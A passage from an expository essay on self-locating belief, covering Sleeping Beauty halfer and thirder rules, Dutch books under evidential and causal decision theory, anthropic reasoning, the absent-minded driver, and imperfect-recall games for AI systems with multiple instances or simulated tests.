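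Briggs explains why thirders avoid this. Suppose some experience, such as seeing red paper, is equally likely at every awakening and never happens twice in the same world. A world with two awakenings is then twice as likely to contain it as a world with one. When Beauty has the experience, she learns that her world contains it, and conditionalizing on this doubles the tails world's weight relative to the heads world. The Thirder Rule had already given the tails world that extra weight. Under the Halfer Rule, the number of awakenings matters only when Beauty can tell them apart.

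Briggs argues that EDT commits people to the Halfer Rule, and so counts the rule's instability as a reason to prefer CDT. (Briggs writes the opposite in the introduction to the dissertation chapter, evidently by mistake.) Briggs calls this reason weak, because people are rarely unsure of their place in the world in this way, and EDT may have other advantages.

A determined halfer might accept 1/3 in Technicolor Beauty, since thirders give that answer too. Conitzer's *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015) describes a case where the halfer's answer is much harder to accept. The researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, showing her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart. If she sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins match?

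The Thirder Rule gives the obvious answer, 1/2. The Halfer Rule gives 1/3, because seeing heads rules out only the world with two tails, and the coins match in one of the three that remain. It also gives 1/3 if she sees tails. If the researchers then tell her the day, whichever it is, her credence goes back to 1/2. She therefore has a credence of 1/3 while knowing that it will soon be 1/2. Halfers often criticize thirders for changing their credence predictably between Sunday and Monday, but this change is harder to excuse, because nobody puts her to sleep or interferes with her memory in between.

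### Two replies for halfers

John Pittard rejects the claim that halfers must answer 1/3 in Technicolor Beauty. Conitzer describes a version of halfing that would keep the answer at 1/2. Beauty treats her present awakening as if someone had picked it at random from all her awakenings in the actual world. If the coin landed heads and the roll was odd, she has only one awakening, and she is certain to see red. In either tails world, only one of her two awakenings has red paper, so the probability of seeing red is 1/2. Her credence in heads is then

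(1 × 1/4) / (1 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 1/2.

The same method gives the right answer for the two matching coins, but it is no longer the Halfer Rule, so Briggs's immunity proof doesn't cover it. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, the method gives heads a credence of 2/3, which makes her a Lewisian halfer and exposes her to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. In a case of Pittard's, it also leads two people with the same information to different credences, and Conitzer notes that a bookmaker could profit by betting with both of them. Pittard argues that the disagreement can be reasonable.

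Zhang replies that Titelbaum's argument treats seeing red and seeing blue as mutually exclusive, although Beauty sees both colors after tails. The probability that she sees red at some point is 3/4, as is the probability for blue. Her credence in heads could be 1/3 given red and 1/3 given blue without being 1/3 overall, and Zhang calculates that her overall credence is still 1/2.

The arithmetic is correct, and it blocks a quick inference from Technicolor Beauty to an answer of 1/3 in the original problem, but it doesn't make the Halfer Rule stable. If Beauty sees a paper and conditionalizes on seeing its color at some point, her credence in heads is 1/3 whichever color it is. Zhang offers a second calculation, in which the probability of red given tails is 1/2. This keeps her credence at 1/2 after she sees the paper, but it gives the same result as picking an awakening at random and has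 the same problem on Monday.

### Conitzer's white, black and gray rooms

The colored paper also threatens Briggs's claim that EDT halfers are safe from Dutch books. Suppose an EDT halfer sees red and is sure that she would choose the same way on seeing blue. Her credence in heads is 1/3, so she values Briggs's waking bet exactly as an EDT thirder does and is vulnerable to the same Dutch book.

A halfer who sides with Pittard would keep her credence at 1/2 and refuse. Conitzer therefore constructed a Dutch book for a case in which halfers and thirders have no reason to disagree about the credences. The researchers always wake Beauty on both days, and she can see the color of her room. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "gray" and "opposite", determines whether Tuesday's room is gray or the opposite color from Monday's.

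| | White, gray | White, opposite | Black, opposite | Black, gray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Monday's room | white | white | black | black |
| Tuesday's room | gray | black | white | gray |
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday's waking bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday's waking bet | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

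The bookmaker offers the waking bet in white and black rooms but never in gray ones. He needs to know only the color of the room, which Beauty can also see, so he isn't deceiving her.

If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last world in the table. Each of the other three has exactly one awakening in a white room, so the Halfer Rule and the Thirder Rule both give each of those worlds a credence of 1/3. Picking an awakening at random gives the same result, because every world has two awakenings.

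If she follows CDT, she counts only the bet in front of her, which is worth

1/3 × (−$24) + 2/3 × $9 = −$2,

and she refuses. If she follows EDT, she takes accepting in the white room as evidence that she also accepts in the black one, since the two situations are mirror images. After "opposite" she therefore expects to win $18, and she values the bet at

1/3 × (−$24) + 2/3 × $18 = +$4.

She accepts, and she accepts in a black room for the same reason. The Sunday bet has an expected profit of $1, so she takes that too. She then loses $2 in every world.

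Judged on Sunday, accepting the waking bet whenever the bookmaker offers it has an expected value of 1/2 × (−$24) + 1/2 × $18 = −$3. The bet looks better in a white room because of a biased sample. Beauty would wake in a black room in three of the four worlds, and accepting there would lose her money only in the world where the coins landed "black" and "gray". She has just ruled out that world, so she counts the black-room bets that win and leaves out the one that loses.

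Briggs's proof allows an EDT halfer to multiply each payoff by the number of awakenings at which she makes the same choice. This is safe if those are the awakenings she can't tell apart, because N_W counts the same awakenings. In a white room, N_W is 1 for each remaining world, so she would refuse the bet at thirder odds if she counted only the white-room payoff. But she counts the black-room payoff too, because she treats her present choice as evidence of what she does there. If it gave her no such evidence, her expected black-room winnings would be the same whether she accepted or refused now, so they would cancel out and the proof would still work.

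In either case, a CDT thirder's bets can't together guarantee a loss, because she accepts a bet in rooms of a given color only if its expected total payoff over all those rooms, judged on Sunday, is positive.

### Denying the link between the rooms

An EDT halfer could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room tells her anything about her choice in a black one. Some formal models of forgetful players build in this assumption. Conitzer grants that it could be reasonable in special circumstances, for example if a brain scan had shown that Beauty uses entirely separate parts of her brain to decide in white rooms and in black ones. But the Dutch book is a problem for EDT if it works in even one version of the story, and the scan might equally show that the color of the room has no influence on how she decides.

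Conitzer also thinks the link is the natural assumption when Beauty has no scan. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you naturally become more confident that she is kind to people on her right, unless you know of some relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear.

The link needn't be perfect. Suppose accepting in a white room, rather than refusing, raises the probability that Beauty accepts in a black room by d. Accepting is then better than refusing by $6 × d − $2, so she accepts whenever d is more than 1/3. Briggs's reason for expecting the same choice at indistinguishable awakenings supports a much stronger link than that, because Beauty has the same desires and the same way of deciding in both rooms, and her beliefs differ only in that white and black are swapped.

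Conitzer suggests that defenders of EDT might adopt a narrower theory, in which an agent's choice counts as evidence about her surroundings, such as what a predictor has put in a box, but not about her other choices. He doubts that anyone can state this theory coherently. An EDT halfer who adopted it would also lose her defense against Hitchcock's original book, which depends on taking her present choice as evidence of her choice on the other day.

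## Copies, forgetful agents and AI systems

Briggs's rules involve counting the positions an agent might occupy, and the arithmetic is the same whether these are awakenings of one person or separate people with identical experiences. The rules therefore also apply to anthropic reasoning, which is inference from the fact that you exist or from your place among other observers.

### Self-indication and self-sampling

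Most writers on anthropic reasoning start from one of two assumptions, which Armstrong (2017) compares in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who might exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you keep the ordinary probability of each world and reason as if you were a random pick from the observers in that world, or from some narrower "reference class" of them.

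SIA gives the same credences as the Thirder Rule, because it gives twice the weight to a world with twice as many observers in your position. Whether SSA matches Briggs's Halfer Rule depends on the reference class, as DiGiovanni (2024) makes clear in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, although writers usually treat SSA as the halfer's assumption. The two match if the class consists of observers with exactly your present evidence, because then you only rule out worlds where nobody has that evidence.

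With a wider reference class, SSA gives more weight to worlds where a larger share of the observers have your evidence. If the class contains all of Beauty's awakenings, SSA is the method Conitzer described for Technicolor Beauty, in which an awakening is picked at random, and it makes her a Lewisian halfer.

Armstrong points out that an even wider reference class brings SSA closer to SIA. Suppose the class also includes two bystanders, however the coin lands. On waking, Beauty's awakenings make up 1/3 of the class after heads and 2/4 after tails, so her credence in heads is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 2/5. With enough bystanders, her credence falls almost to 1/3, even though they have nothing to do with the coin.

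### A thousand copies

Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with 1 copy of you and one with 1,000, and all the copies have the same experiences. Your credence in the larger world is 1/2 under the Halfer Rule and 1000/1001, or about 99.9 percent, under the Thirder Rule. A bookmaker offers every copy a bet that wins $1 in the larger world and loses $100 in the smaller one.

A CDT thirder values her own bet at

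1000/1001 × $1 − 1/1001 × $100 ≈ $0.90.

An EDT halfer who cares about the total winnings of all the copies values accepting at

1/2 × $1,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $450.

Both accept, and both would keep accepting until the possible loss reached $1,000, so they make the same bets despite having very different beliefs.

Whether the EDT halfer and the CDT thirder agree depends on what the copies care about. If the EDT halfer cares only about her own winnings, she leaves the other 999 copies' winnings out of her calculation. She then values the bet at 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × $100 = −$49.50 and refuses it. The CDT thirder still values it at $0.90, because she was already counting only her own bet.

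This is easy to miss in Beauty's case because people normally care about money they win on other days. Armstrong rightly objects that Briggs and Hitchcock rely on an unstated assumption about how much each agent values the others. If the copies keep their money separate and don't care about each other, a total loss across all of them need not be a loss to any one of them.

### Settling the acts without the credences

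Armstrong's response is to work out what agents should do without first asking what they should believe. Suppose that at every awakening Beauty can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays £x each time and cares about her total winnings, the policy is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2,

so she should pay anything up to £2/3. If she cares about the average over her awakenings, it is worth 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1/2 − x, and she should stop at £1/2. These are the prices one would expect from a thirder and a halfer, but neither calculation uses a credence that Beauty has on waking.

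Selfish copies are harder because the price they should pay for a bet depends on what "selfish" means. Armstrong imagines that one of two people, Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, wakes after heads, and that both wake after tails. If Sleeping Beauty values only herself, a bet on tails loses her £x with probability 1/4 and gains her £(1 − x) with probability 1/2, so she should pay at most £2/3. If she also values Snow White in the heads world where Snow White wakes instead, she should pay at most £1/2.

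The argument for these prices is that Beauty would commit herself to them on Sunday if she could. For copies who had no Sunday on which to commit, Armstrong adds the principle that how a problem arose shouldn't affect what to do in it. The selfish cases need another principle, that agents should choose alike in two situations if the possible combinations of choices and the resulting payoffs are the same. Armstrong admits that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle because it assumes that the copies choose together.

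Anthropic Decision Theory extends the approach to agents who aren't identical. Two agents may share a belief about how their choices are connected, such as "we will both choose the same way", which comes true if they both hold it. An agent following the theory adopts such a belief with anyone who would do the same, then maximizes expected value using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

Armstrong's conclusion that probability is the wrong tool for these problems goes further than the argument supports. The coupon calculations show that Beauty can choose well without a credence in heads, but she may still want to know how confident to be, even if nobody offers her a coupon.

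### The absent-minded driver

Beauty's choices don't affect how many times she wakes. In other problems of imperfect recall, where an agent loses information she once had, her choices affect which situations she reaches. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known example in 1997. A driver on a highway can reach up to two exits. The first leads somewhere dangerous (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. The two exits form one information set, a group of decision points that the agent can't tell apart.

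If the driver can't randomize, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. Under that plan he passes both exits, so when he reaches one, he may think it equally likely to be the first or the second. Turning off, just this once, then looks worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he gets by driving on. Battigalli (1997) notes that the driver may not want to carry out the plan that was best at the start, even though his preferences over outcomes never change.

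Now let him continue with probability p at each exit. His expected payoff ex ante, meaning before he sets off, is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Whether he will stick to this plan depends on his decision theory and on how he forms beliefs along the way. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define two belief rules that extend thirding and halving to problems like this:

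- Generalized thirding: the probability of being at a decision point is the probability of reaching it, divided by the expected number of visits to its information set.
- Generalized double halving: the probability of being on a route that passes through the information set is the probability of that route, divided by the probability of reaching the set at least once.

Under the 2/3 plan, the driver is certain to reach the first exit and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so he expects 5/3 visits. Thirding gives him a credence of 3/5 that he is at the first exit and 2/5 that he is at the second. If he follows CDT, he assumes he will keep to the plan at any other exit. Turning off is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing from the first exit is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2, so continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5. Since the two options are worth the same, he has no reason to depart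 from the plan.

A driver who follows EDT and double halving reaches the same answer more directly. He was certain to reach an exit, so he learns nothing about his route from reaching one. If he changes p now, he assumes that he changes it at both exits. So he again maximizes 4p − 3p² and chooses 2/3.

Combining EDT with thirding upsets the plan. Suppose the driver keeps the credences 3/5 and 2/5 and considers continuing with a new probability q. This looks worth

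3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = (8 + 6q − 9q²) / 5,

which is highest at q = 1/3. A driver who follows that policy from the start can expect only 1, instead of 4/3. He gives too much weight to the routes that reach the second exit, much as the EDT thirder in Briggs's book gives too much weight to tails. He could let his credences change along with q, but he would then prefer a q of about 0.53, which is still too low.

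### Where the safe pairings disagree

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a general version of this result in 2022, building on Piccione and Rubinstein. A strategy is an equilibrium for a pairing if an agent with that pairing never has a reason to depart from it. Every strategy that is optimal ex ante is an equilibrium for EDT with double halving, and every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium for CDT with thirding, but neither converse holds.

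A comment on the online essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* shows how badly a CDT thirder can do. It changes the driver's payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both, so he should keep driving. But if his plan is always to turn off, he is sure that he is at the first exit, and he expects that if he continued he would turn off at the second and get 0. So he turns off now and gets 1. A driver who follows EDT reasons that if he continues here he continues at both exits, so he drives on and gets 2.

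EDT halvers can also fail to reach a better strategy when doing so requires changing their choices at more than one information set. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player earns 1 by choosing R at one information set and Y at another. She could earn 5/4 on average by randomizing between L and R at the first and choosing X at the second. But either change alone would leave her worse off, so she makes neither.

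Problems of this kind don't arise in what Conitzer calls additive games (*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, 2015), where an agent's choice doesn't affect how often she wakes, what she knows later or how much her other choices are worth. Conitzer proves that in these games a CDT thirder always maximizes her ex ante expected payout, while a CDT halfer sometimes fails to. The result covers Briggs's bets, which are additive. It is stronger than immunity to a Dutch book, since an agent can avoid a certain loss and still do badly on average.

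Outside additive games, payouts are a poor guide to credences. Conitzer describes a game in which Beauty always wakes three times and presses Left or Right at each waking. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she follows CDT and assumes that her other two presses match each other. Whether those are both Left or both Right, pressing Right now earns her an extra $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would have paid $200.

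This game has no coin, and her credences are not in dispute. Conitzer then adds a 1 percent chance of a different game, which pays $100 for each press of Left. If Beauty knows the odds, she still presses Right. If she is mistakenly 99 percent confident that she is in the other game, she presses Left and earns more on average.

EDT halfers are guaranteed to do as well as CDT thirders in additive games only if a choice is evidence solely about other choices in the same information set. Tewolde and colleagues include this restriction in their definition. Conitzer's example of the white and black rooms shows what can happen without it. An EDT halfer who also treats a choice as evidence about choices in other information sets may abandon even a plan that is optimal ex ante.

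### AI systems that forget

Human forgetting is hard to model because people don't forget according to fixed rules. Software can, and Tewolde and colleagues give several reasons why an AI system might lack information that it had elsewhere or earlier:

- Privacy. A driving assistant takes over when the human makes a serious mistake. It has to judge how good the driver is in general, but it may not store information about that person.
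- Distribution. A recommendation system runs on many phones that are out of contact with each other for a day. To learn what people like, it should vary what it shows, so each phone has to randomize.
- Many instances. Users run the same program in different places, and no instance knows what the others have just seen.
- Testing. Developers run an agent in a simulation to check that it will behave well, and the agent later acts in the real world without knowing what it did in the test.

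These are reasons to study the models, and Tewolde and colleagues do not report how any deployed assistant reasons about its other instances. Developers have, however, used imperfect recall in poker programs. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em relied on simplified versions of the game in which a player forgets unimportant details of the past. This leaves more computing power for representing the present in detail.

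The ex ante view is useful to a developer who wants the best overall result, because she chooses the policy before any instance runs. But Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in all cases unless P = NP. Under a similar assumption, no efficient method can find a good approximation in general, even when there is only one information set.

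CDT-thirding equilibria are easier to look for, because they correspond to a condition on the slope of the ex ante payoff. In the original driver problem the payoff is 4p − 3p², so its slope is 4 − 6p. A CDT thirder compares continuing with turning off. Multiplied by the expected number of visits, 1 + p, the advantage of continuing is

(4 − 3p) + p − 4p = 4 − 6p.

The two expressions are the same. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so a strategy is a CDT-thirding equilibrium exactly when no small change to it improves the payoff to first order. A computer can therefore search for one with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest.

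Even so, finding such an equilibrium to very high precision is as hard as a large family of local search problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives efficient methods for finding both kinds of equilibrium at moderate precision, though for EDT with double halving the number of actions at each information set must be fixed. Deciding whether any equilibrium of either kind reaches a given payoff remains NP-hard.

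Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT-thirding equilibria should be used because they are relatively easy to find. That may be a good reason for an engineer, who needs some workable policy. But in the modified driver problem, a gradient search that started near "always turn off" would converge to that policy, which yields half the available payoff.

### Agents who may be in a predictor's simulation

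Simulation also changes what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor finds out what you will do by simulating you, and you can't tell whether you are the real agent or the simulation. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through the consequences. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If you are the real agent, it costs you $1,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is better by

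1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

CDT now gives the answer for which EDT is known, provided that a simulated agent cares about what the real one receives.

With a less accurate predictor, the problem can have the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin, fills the opaque box at random after heads, and runs the simulation after tails. You then choose once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder's credence that she is the simulation is 1/3, and a halfer's is 1/4 if she divides her credence in tails equally between the two choices.

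With a million dollars at stake, a CDT thirder and a CDT halfer both take one box. If the prize is only $2,500, taking one box is still better ex ante, by 1/2 × $2,500 − $1,000 = $250. The thirder takes one box, since she calculates its advantage as 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $167. The halfer calculates it as 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125 and takes both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and other agents whose behavior depends on yours in more complicated ways. If the dependence is smooth enough, CDT always accepts the policy that is best ex ante, though it may accept worse policies too. If a tiny change in your policy can cause a jump in someone else's, then in some cases no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs makes CDT accept the best policy. The approach is also less persuasive when the predictor runs no simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that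 you might then identify with the prediction itself because it matches your behavior, but it is hard to see why this match should make you think you might be a prediction.

### Does updating count the evidence twice?

The trouble with EDT thirders doesn't require amnesia or a varying number of copies. In *EDT with updating double counts*, Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines having a credence of 1/2 in a mathematical statement. A calculator that is right 99 percent of the time then reports that the statement is true. With a credence of 99 percent, he obviously shouldn't accept a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false.

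But suppose the universe is so large that N copies of him face the same question with separate calculators, and he cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see the same report as he does. If it is false, only 0.01N do. An EDT agent who has raised his credence to 99 percent values accepting at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N,

so he takes a terrible bet. The calculator's reliability has affected both his credence and the number of copies he expects to bet with him.

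Christiano concludes that EDT agents should calculate with their original probabilities and use the evidence only to judge which copies they are deciding for. The Halfer Rule has the same effect here. Some copy sees this report whether or not the statement is true, so a halfer's credence stays at 1/2. She values the bet at 1/2 × 0.99N × $1 − 1/2 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N and refuses it. Her bets are sensible, but her credence is hard to accept, because seeing a reliable calculator's answer has made her no more confident than before.

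DiGiovanni defends EDT agents who do update. He argues that your beliefs about the world shouldn't depend on which decision theory is right or on how altruistic you are. He also denies that a Dutch book shows a mistake. If Beauty could commit herself on Sunday, she would rule out the losing combination of bets. Otherwise, she should act on what she believes when she wakes, and by then she no longer has her Sunday perspective.

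This is a consistent position, and it separates belief from betting more cleanly than Briggs does. It has some odd consequences, however. A comment on Christiano's post describes an EDT thirder who can give $10 to charity or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning $100 for the charity. She plans to buy the ticket and, if she wins, to make 1,000 copies of herself as she is now, still deciding. Given that plan, most of the people who might be in her position are in the world where she wins. She therefore expects the ticket to bring in

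$100 × (1,001 × 0.01) / (1,001 × 0.01 + 0.99) = $91,

although its expected value by ordinary standards is $1.

In 2026, in *Lukas Finnveden's Shortform*, Finnveden regarded such results as accounting errors that an EDT agent should avoid by never updating its original probabilities. But he doubted that real agents could follow this advice, because they don't start with a complete and consistent set of probabilities. They have to build one by reasoning, and he argued that updating on a mathematical proof can cause the same double counting as updating on an observation. One commenter accepted the updating agent's bet on the calculator and blamed the lottery plan on EDT itself, which favors whichever act would be the best news. Finnveden had not found a way to build the starting probabilities that avoids the problem.
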